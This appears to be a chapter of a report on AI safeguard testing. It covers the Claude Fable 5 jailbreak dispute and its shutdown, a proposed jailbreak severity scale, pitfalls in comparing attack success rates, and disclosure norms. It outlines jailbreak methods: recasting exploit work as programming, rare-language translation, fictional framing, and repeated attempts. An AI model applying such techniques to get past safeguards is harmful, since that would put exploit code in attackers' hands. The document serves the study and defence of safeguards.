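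A single answer may be enough to cause some harms. By the paper's own account, its kind of safety case is difficult to justify where a few requests can do significant damage, as a working attack on widely used software could. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the American government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

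## The Claude Fable 5 dispute over what a pass means

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night nobody could use it. The safeguards had passed by Anthropic's standard, because no tester had found a universal jailbreak. American officials seem to have considered them a failure because somebody had bypassed them at all.

### From launch to shutdown and back

The shutdown began with a warning from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about cyber attacks that its safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon reported this to the government on 11 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

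It's unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. An unnamed source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

On Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if that person worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

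The department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### What Amazon found

Amazon's technique was to reword security work as ordinary programming. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who described it on the website of her firm, Luta Security. Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Most of what the public knows about it therefore comes from Anthropic and an expert Anthropic chose.

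Accounts differ on what the model did. According to Fortune (2026), Moussouris wrote that Fable 5 produced repairs, which the researchers turned into test scripts by hand. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model itself wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company's first statement, on 12 June, had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor flaws.

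Anthropic says many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing they couldn't already get from other products.

But these tests don't show what the technique could do with harder code. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed a better experiment. Testers would take real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would attack the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If Fable 5 did better, the technique would have unlocked some of the capability that the safeguards are meant to contain. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no such capability,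 but its post describes only the easier comparison, in which weaker models repeated what Fable 5 had done.

The exploit also seems to count as a failure by Anthropic's own definition. Anthropic's longer account of the safeguards, published in early July, puts developing exploits in a category called "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5's classifiers should block. Finding flaws that other models can already find is in a lower-risk category, much of which Anthropic blocks only as a precaution. So most of what Amazon obtained was material blocked as a precaution, but the exploit apparently wasn't. The exploit isn't very dangerous, since Haiku 4.5 can also write it, but it does show that the classifiers missed something they should have caught.

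### Anthropic's standard

Anthropic's statement on the day of the shutdown, reprinted by IT-Online, combines two of the pass criteria from the previous section. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had found no universal jailbreak in "thousands of hours" of red-teaming. It also argued that its safeguards made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already on the market.

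The red-teaming is good evidence about universal jailbreaks. If testers spent 3,000 hours without finding one, for example, then by the rule of three a similar attacker would have at most about a 4% chance of finding one in 40 hours. The red-teaming provides no such limit for narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic didn't claim it did. The company expected people to find some and relied on monitoring to catch those who used them. It also kept customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate.

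Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It wrote that applying that standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. That prediction is hard to dispute, since AISI's Davies reported that his team could jailbreak every leading model.

However, even a narrow jailbreak can do serious harm if it produces an attack on widely used software. Anthropic's better argument is that Amazon's jailbreak produced nothing new, which would be just as good an argument if the technique had been universal. But that argument depends on the tests with weaker models, which Anthropic ran itself.

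Over 100 security experts and executives supported Anthropic in an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group, according to SC Media. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, the signatories argued that the controls took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They also wrote that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely so, at finding flaws.

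That last claim fits the examples in Amazon's report better than it fits the model as a whole. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model, and Mythos 5 far outperformed Opus 4.8 in the Firefox test. The government had good reason to worry about the capabilities the safeguards were meant to block, even if Amazon hadn't accessed them.

### The government's standard

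The government never published a pass criterion. Just Security noted that the government hadn't published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The standard therefore has to be inferred from officials' remarks, many of them anonymous.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the clearest on-the-record explanation in July. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He also said there had been no review across government agencies and that the law didn't require one.

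David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). CyberScoop reported that officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

This reasoning is right about the technique, because rewording a request takes little skill. But an adversary who copied Amazon would get the same results Amazon did. To conclude that the adversary could also operate a cyberweapon, officials had to assume that the same technique, or a similar one, would give access to Fable 5's strongest abilities. They may have had evidence for this, but they haven't published any.

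Officials didn't apply the same standard to every model. One official told Axios that other products didn't raise comparable concern because they were less capable than Mythos. So the rule seems to have been that a model at least as capable as Mythos fails if anyone demonstrates a bypass. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) lists making Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak as one way to resolve the dispute, but notes that this may be impossible.

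Tying the rule to capability makes sense, since a failure matters more when the model can do more damage. But Fable 5 would have failed this rule before its launch. Its system card described AISI's jailbreak for single cyber questions, and Trajectory Labs had exploited a Firefox flaw despite the safeguards. The Trajectory Labs result looks more serious than Amazon's. An official complained to Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible, which Anthropic had itself acknowledged in writing at launch.

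Another possible standard is that a developer must quickly fix a reported jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to do one or the other. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

This demand is much more reasonable than requiring unbreakable safeguards, because a developer can meet it. It also resembles the advice in AISI's guide to keep reassessing safeguards after release. But a rule about repairs needs a deadline and a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to need fixing, and the two sides had not agreed on either.

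### What the two sides dispute

Axios, Nolan and Tom's Hardware give conflicting accounts of what happened before the shutdown. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in how the events are reported.

| Question | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the launch? | Anthropic failed to "honor" a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity | The government explicitly approved it |
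| Did Anthropic refuse to act on the jailbreak? | Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| How much warning did it get? | Officials spent hours asking it to cooperate | It had 90 minutes to take down the models and got no details of the threat |
| Did suspected Chinese access play a part? | Yes, according to unnamed sources quoted by Semafor | Officials didn't raise it when discussing the jailbreak |

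The question about China matters most for interpreting the case, because if officials believed that a Chinese-linked group had already gained access to Mythos or used the jailbreak, they were reacting to possible misuse as well as to a test result. Nolan adds that it was unclear how the government came to suspect this or what evidence it had. Anthropic and the administration were also already fighting over military use of the company's models, although Sacks denied that this was related to the order.

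### What ended the dispute

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the specific technique now fails in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the output may be too vague to help an attacker. It also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

Both claims come from Anthropic alone. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an essay on the episode, states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic claims less than that in its post. If Anthropic described CAISI's verdict correctly, the verdict is awkward for the government, because Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses models, and its researchers apparently thought highly even of the safeguards that officials had treated as a failure.

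The settlement included promises from Anthropic as well as the classifier. In the letter that partly restored Mythos 5, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. The letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), says a licence is "no longer required". Outsiders can't tell whether the government would have accepted 95% instead of 99% with the same promises.

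### What 99% shows about the next jailbreak

Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts behind its figure or how much they varied. To show with 95% confidence that the safeguards block over 99% of attempts, testers would need about 300 varied attempts, all of them blocked. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 70 times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. Repeated attempts are probably not that independent, though, and they might get the account banned.

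A bigger limitation is that Anthropic trained the classifier on the same behaviour it was then tested against. A high score shows that the repair worked, but the next attacker will probably use a different attack, as AISI did after OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6. FAR.AI's later null result on Fable 5 covers many more techniques, but those attacks were also prepared in advance.

The 99% result is some evidence about techniques that resemble Amazon's. Anthropic reports that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This suggests that it learned a broader pattern, because a filter that recognised only the researchers' wording would have had little effect on other users. The classifier may therefore stop other attempts to pass off security work as programming. It would probably do less against an unrelated approach, such as a cipher, and finding out would require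 testing it on techniques that Anthropic hadn't used in training.

Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, she was too pessimistic about blocking it, but the extra false positives support her second claim. Anthropic lists debugging and repairing simple flaws among the harmless uses that its classifiers aren't supposed to block.

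Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, but even a small increase could affect many people. Suppose that 100 out of a million coding requests use Amazon's technique. A classifier that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would block about 1,000 harmless requests, or ten for every jailbreak it stops. That would be worthwhile if each jailbreak were dangerous, but not if each only obtained something that Haiku 4.5 would provide anyway.

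### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic thought that the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks had contributed to the dispute. When it announced Fable 5's return, it also announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos in cyber defence. The first draft, published in early July, proposes a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score has four parts:

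| Dimension | Question | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | One technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into a real attack? | Success on the first or second try, with little skill |
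| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | A technique that is already public |

Assessors add up the four scores to get a level. They can't lower that level, but they can raise it if the sum understates the danger, for example because a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. In two of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration from common tutorials gets CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

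If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, the scoring stops at CJS-0 regardless of the other dimensions. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been severe. The same output today would get CJS-0, because every scanner can already find the flaw.

By Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's jailbreak would also have scored CJS-0. It would probably have scored high for ease of use and, once the press had described it, for discoverability, but neither would have counted without a capability gain. An official who believed the technique could unlock harder attacks would have given it some capability gain, and the other dimensions would then have raised the level. Using the scale would have shown the two sides that they disagreed about capability gain, which an experiment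 like thezvi's could have tested, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute by itself.

The rule about capability gain rates a jailbreak by what it has produced so far, but a developer also needs to know what it reveals about the safeguards. A bypass that produces only harmless code could be the first sign of a weakness that somebody later uses for something worse. The baseline also moves as other products improve. If a rival released a model as capable as Mythos with weak safeguards, many serious jailbreaks of Fable 5 would drop to CJS-0 without Fable 5 becoming any safer. Judging a model by the risk of others on the market has the same problem.

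Resilient Cyber objects that companies would own the scale that rates their own models. It also points out that the four dimensions don't capture how much more serious a jailbreak is in a model that can act on a company's live systems than the same jailbreak is in a customer service chatbot. It would prefer to merge the work with a scoring system from OWASP, a nonprofit for software security. The essay's author is a founding member of that project, but so are people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the American government, which may make a merger easier.

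Anthropic called its version of the scale an early draft and asked for criticism. The Frontier Model Forum has also drafted a shared scale, so the industry may yet settle on one. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. Its draft sets no level at which a government should take a model offline, so officials and a developer could agree that a jailbreak is CJS-2 and still disagree about whether to take the model offline.

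## Reporting results without misleading readers

Most people who rely on a safeguard test never read it. During the Fable 5 dispute, the public had to judge the safeguards from Anthropic's mention of "thousands of hours" of red-teaming and from officials' remarks to reporters. The details left out of a safeguard test's summary often determine what the result means.

### From a 40-fold difference to a 40-fold improvement

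One figure is easy to trace from the test to press coverage. In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that it took over seven hours to jailbreak one model using biological misuse requests, about 40 times as long as the 10 minutes it took for a model released six months earlier. AISI also mentioned the two models and the biological domain in its short summary of the report.

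The UK government's press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was less careful. It said the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose "from minutes to several hours between model generations" and called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The notes to editors refer to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), but the factsheet has nothing on what improved 40-fold.

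News outlets shortened the claim further. According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), testers took 40 times longer to get past the safeguards "than two years ago". Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* left out that number but kept the increase in time from minutes to hours. The table shows which details remained.

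| Detail in AISI's report | UK government | MLex | Computer Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requests concerned biological misuse | Missing | Missing | Missing; presented as a cyber security finding |
| AISI compared two models | "Between model generations" | Missing | "Across multiple model generations" |
| The models came out six months apart | Missing | "Than two years ago" | Missing |
| The quick jailbreak was already public, and the slow one was new | Missing | Missing | Missing |
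| The models complied, but their answers may not have been accurate or usable by a novice | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Someone who read only the press release could reasonably conclude that safeguards in general had become 40 times stronger, but AISI reported much less progress outside biology. The phrase "model generations" also suggests successive versions of one company's product, but AISI didn't say who made either model.

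MLex also got the dates wrong, perhaps by using the two-year period that all of AISI's testing covers. Even the original ratio is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from one search per model.

The government did include the most important caveats, that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies. Still, the loss of detail was avoidable. Transformer's news story *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* included AISI's explanation that differences in robustness mostly reflect how much effort companies put into their defences.

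The government could have written, "An expert took about 40 times as long to jailbreak the newer of two models on biological misuse requests." That sentence is accurate and shorter than the original wording, and it would have been much harder to misreport.

### FAR.AI's "did not fail once"

FAR.AI itself gave the press release for its leaderboard a misleading headline, *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail once* (2026). Timm and colleagues had been more careful in the technical report, writing that the two models' safeguards "did not fail in testing here" and that this doesn't guarantee security.

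The headline covers only universal jailbreaks. An attack that got some answers but fell short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold didn't count as a failure of the safeguards. The headline is also false if read literally, because GPT-5.6 Sol answered one harmful request without any jailbreak.

The press release has a frank section near the end, "What the results do not say", which covers the main limits of the test. But few people who see the headline in a search result will read that far. The headline also seems to contradict AISI, whose experts repeatedly jailbroke GPT-5.6 before its launch.

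FAR.AI's summaries sometimes made a model look weaker than the test showed. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". But Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreak for that model, and the $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain. Readers therefore can't assume that simplified results always make a product look better.

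A better headline would have been "1,500 prepared attacks yield no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol". It includes the kind of attack and the kind of success, the two facts readers need to understand why AISI could get a different result.

### Why success rates from different tests don't compare

Attack success rates from different tests often measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a medical example in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A 65% survival rate on a new treatment and a 40% rate on the standard one don't show that the new treatment is better if the first figure is for two years and the second is for three.

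Comparing the rates from two safeguard tests is meaningful only under two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Collecting more data doesn't satisfy either condition, because a larger sample only narrows the margin of error around what may be the wrong number.

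The simplest way to break the first condition is to report results over different numbers of attempts. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. One tester could honestly report 5% and another 40% for the same attack on the same model.

Nor can a reader convert one figure into the other without knowing how the successes are spread across requests:

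| Chance of success per attempt | Requests answered after one attempt | Requests answered after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every request | 5% | 40% |
| 10% on half of the requests, 0% on the rest | 5% | 33% |
| 100% on one request in 20, 0% on the rest | 5% | 5% |

Chouldechova and colleagues varied a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its replies are. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution of success rates across 100 harmful requests changed greatly. Two settings that look equally safe after one attempt may therefore look quite different after 50.

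The choice of judge can have an even larger effect. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests. They compared three judges: a check for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model following the grading instructions from StrongREJECT. One attack, which translated requests into languages rare in training data, had a success rate of 96.0% under the phrase check, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the language model. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third.

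The researchers looked at one model's replies to the translation attack. In 31 of 50 cases, the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it. The phrase check counts these replies as successes because they contain no refusal.

Neither judge was consistently stricter, so a reader can't correct for the disagreement by moving all of one judge's scores up or down. The classifier gave the translation attack a much higher score than the language model did, but it gave an attack based on fictional scenarios 0%, compared with the language model's 37.3%. Without independent labels for each reply, a reader can't tell which judge was wrong.

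Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many replies each could use. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrote requests succeeded on 64% of them, while the fiction attack, which had only one reply per request, succeeded on 32%. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five replies per request, rewriting fell to 16% and fiction rose to 66%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the new reply limit may not explain the whole change.

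The next experiment used no jailbreak. The researchers sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, unchanged, at the default temperature of a popular tool for running models. None of the three judges had recorded a success with one reply per request, but with 100 replies the language-model judge found that Llama 2 had answered half of the requests at least once. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. A tester who compares 100 attempts at a jailbreak with a single plain request would credit the jailbreak with successes that repetition alone could have produced.

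The method of averaging can change a result even when the requests, judge and number of attempts are the same. Suppose an attack works on 10% of 90 fraud requests and 50% of 10 biology requests. It works on 14% of all requests, but the average of the two domains' success rates is 30%. Either number is defensible, but a report that gives only one should say which it is.

Results are even harder to compare when testers use different requests, as OpenAI and SecureBio did when each tested GPT-6 Astra with its own biology questions. Even a precise definition of success doesn't guarantee a useful test. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a harmful reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that every tester could apply consistently without learning anything about safety.

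The percentages in the study by Nguyen and colleagues shouldn't be applied to commercial products. The models are small, the researchers didn't repeat the full experiment, and nobody independently checked the language model judge, which also helped to build or guide some of the attacks. But these weaknesses don't affect the arithmetic of repeated attempts, and a judge that accepts a translated question as an answer would be unreliable for any model.

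Success rates are much easier to compare within a single test, so FAR.AI's ranking of four models is more reliable than one assembled from four companies' system cards. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that applies this principle by using the same criteria to measure each system with and without attacks.

Testers could also report more than a single number. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a curve showing how many requests an attack gets answered as the number of attempts grows. Readers could look at the first few attempts to assess casual attackers and at the hundredth to assess persistent ones. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Maple, Kumar and Tapwal's *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), which calls for reporting the distribution of success rates across different settings.

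### GovAI's proposals for biological safeguards

In 2026, GovAI made seven recommendations for evaluating safeguards against biological misuse. Two of them concern comparisons between companies. Under these, developers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the false positive rate on harmless prompts. They would also report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs after a bypass.

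Performance after a bypass may be the most useful of these results, because it shows what the safeguards are preventing. If two models are equally easy to jailbreak but only one then gives competent help with a pathogen, that model's safeguards matter much more. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* similarly argues for publishing results both with and without safeguards, since on their own, results with safeguards can hide a dangerous capability and results without them can't show whether the safeguards work.

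SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a possible shared benchmark that covers usefulness as well as safety. Like any fixed test, it would lose value as developers learned to pass it.

GovAI also wants a separate judgement for each major deployment configuration (a combination of product, access tier and safeguards). A single judgement on GPT-6 Astra, for example, would hide the fact that verified defenders can get far more help with exploits than ordinary users can. Separate judgements mean more work for developers, but developers already choose and configure these safeguards separately.

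Under the other recommendations, developers would specify how their safeguards must get stronger as a model becomes more helpful for biological work, even if it stays within the same official capability tier, and explain how they reassess the safeguards after new findings. To support legitimate science, vetted researchers would get access to more capable versions, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes the model's restrictions.

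GovAI acknowledges that the seven recommendations aren't a complete method. Most current evaluations test the model's own safeguards but not access controls or monitoring after launch, so a company that followed all seven could still have gaps in its evidence.

### A precedent from capability testing

Reports on capability tests had the same problems earlier, and researchers have already written a standard for such reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard grades how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test can still get a good grade if the developer describes it fully.

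Several of its requirements would suit safeguard tests with little change. Developers must identify the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the methods used to get the best performance out of the model. They must give the number of runs and the uncertainty. They should state in advance which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. They should also report how long they had to interpret the results before launch and whether anyone seriously disagreed with the interpretation.

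*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, fully described how testers elicited the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would prove the developer's conclusions wrong.

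The companies could have learned a lot from each other. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. For any single test, the best report met or partly met only about half of the applicable criteria.

An undisclosed choice of test format can hide a real difference between models, as one of the audit's examples shows. OpenAI used an easier format of the virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the test's creators used the harder format they recommend, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are tied at the top of FAR.AI's leaderboard with zero universal jailbreaks, but a harder test might likewise reveal a difference between them.

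The audit has limits. Grading involved judgement, although two analysts worked independently on most tests and the companies could object to the results. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, so current practice may be better. The audit also did not cover red-teaming. A standard for safeguard tests would need to cover things that a benchmark doesn't have, such as the hours attackers spent and the repairs made between rounds.

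### What a report should state

The cases so far suggest ten facts that a report on safeguards should include. The report should also state which of these facts the tester doesn't know.

| Fact to report | What readers may wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|
| Product version, type of access and active safeguards | The result covers every product with the same name |
| Domain and type of task | Strong biology safeguards mean strong cyber safeguards, or a chat test covers long tasks |
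| Threat actor | Safeguards that stop a novice would also stop a state agency |
| Effort and skill, including hours per person and tools | A hundred people working 10 hours each are equivalent to one person working 1,000 |
| Help given to testers and exemptions from bans | A real attacker would find the work equally easy |
| Success rule, and whether the tester set it beforehand | "No jailbreak" means that no harmful answer got through |
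| Result with its uncertainty, including partial successes | Finding nothing means that there was nothing to find |
| Fixes and retests | The version on sale is the one that testers attacked |
| False positives | A product that blocks nearly everything is simply well protected |
| Date of the test | The result still holds against current attacks |

Suppose a developer advertises that its product, Model X, "withstood 3,000 hours of red-teaming". The claim includes one of the ten facts, and only part of that one. With invented details, an accurate version might read:

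> Between 2 and 27 March 2026, 60 contractors spent 3,000 hours trying to get the chat app of Model X, version 4.1, to help with biological weapons. The developer wanted to know whether people with some jailbreaking experience but no inside knowledge could get past the safeguards. The contractors used ordinary accounts and their own software. The developer switched off account bans and showed them two of the ten test questions in advance. It had decided beforehand to count an attack as successful if it got answers to at least eight of the ten questions, each with at least half the detail that the unprotected model gave. Nobody found such an attack. None of the 25 contractors who worked for at least 40 hours succeeded, so a similar person could still have up to an 11% chance of succeeding in 40 hours (95% confidence). Four attacks got detailed answers to between one and three questions. The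 developer blocked these attacks, and the contractors who found them could not get them working again in another 50 hours. The version on sale since 14 April includes the fixes. Its safeguards block 3 in 1,000 harmless biology questions. Nobody tested cyber attacks, long tasks or the version for business customers.

The original claim sounds as though the product is safe from everyone. The longer version supports a narrower conclusion, that most people like the contractors would probably fail to find a universal biology jailbreak in a working week. It also gives readers specifics to dispute. They could argue that half the unprotected model's detail is too high a threshold, or that the four partial successes were serious enough to delay the launch.

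The 11% figure is worth reporting because readers given only the 3,000-hour total would probably assume that people don't get better with practice and calculate a more flattering 4%.

A headline can't hold every fact about a test, but it can include the domain, the product, the testers and the kind of success they sought, as in "Contractors found no universal biology jailbreak for Model X's chat app in 3,000 hours". The other facts can follow in the text, provided that the developer publishes them.

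### Openness and help for attackers

Most of the ten facts would be of little use to an attacker. The dangerous details are the technique, the layer that failed and any weakness the developer hasn't fixed.

FAR.AI showed that a tester can explain how it tested a model without giving readers a working attack. Timm and colleagues published their thresholds, judges, error rates and broad classes of technique, along with two shortened replies from jailbroken models. They left out the jailbreaks and gave the full transcripts only to the affected companies.

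When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including a statement from that party in the public report. This would have helped in the Fable 5 dispute, where the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's praise for the safeguards. The statement would have to confirm specifics such as the testers' hours, the version they attacked and the result, because a general statement like "We reviewed the tests" would be much less useful.

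Developers can also use security as an excuse to withhold details. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that methods and results were often very opaque, and concluded that concern about releasing hazardous information was unlikely to fully explain this. A developer that withholds how many hours its testers worked should have to explain how an attacker could use that number.

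GovAI's breakdown by type of biological risk would help officials see where protection is weak, but it would show attackers the same thing. Naming the models with the weakest safeguards carries a similar risk. FAR.AI named them anyway, while AISI didn't. FAR.AI's choice seems right for attacks assembled from public techniques, since attackers could easily find the weakness on their own and customers couldn't. For a new technique found by experts with inside access, it makes more sense to publish the overall result and wait for a fix before releasing a detailed breakdown. Waiting doesn't help with downloadable models, since developers can't patch them.

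Outside researchers may also have no safe way to give a developer the details of an attack privately. Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue in AI Frontiers that AI needs a disclosure system like the one cybersecurity has had for decades. Without one, a researcher who finds a serious jailbreak may have to choose between keeping quiet and posting it publicly. With a reliable private channel, the researcher could send the working attack to the developer and publish only the test conditions and the result.
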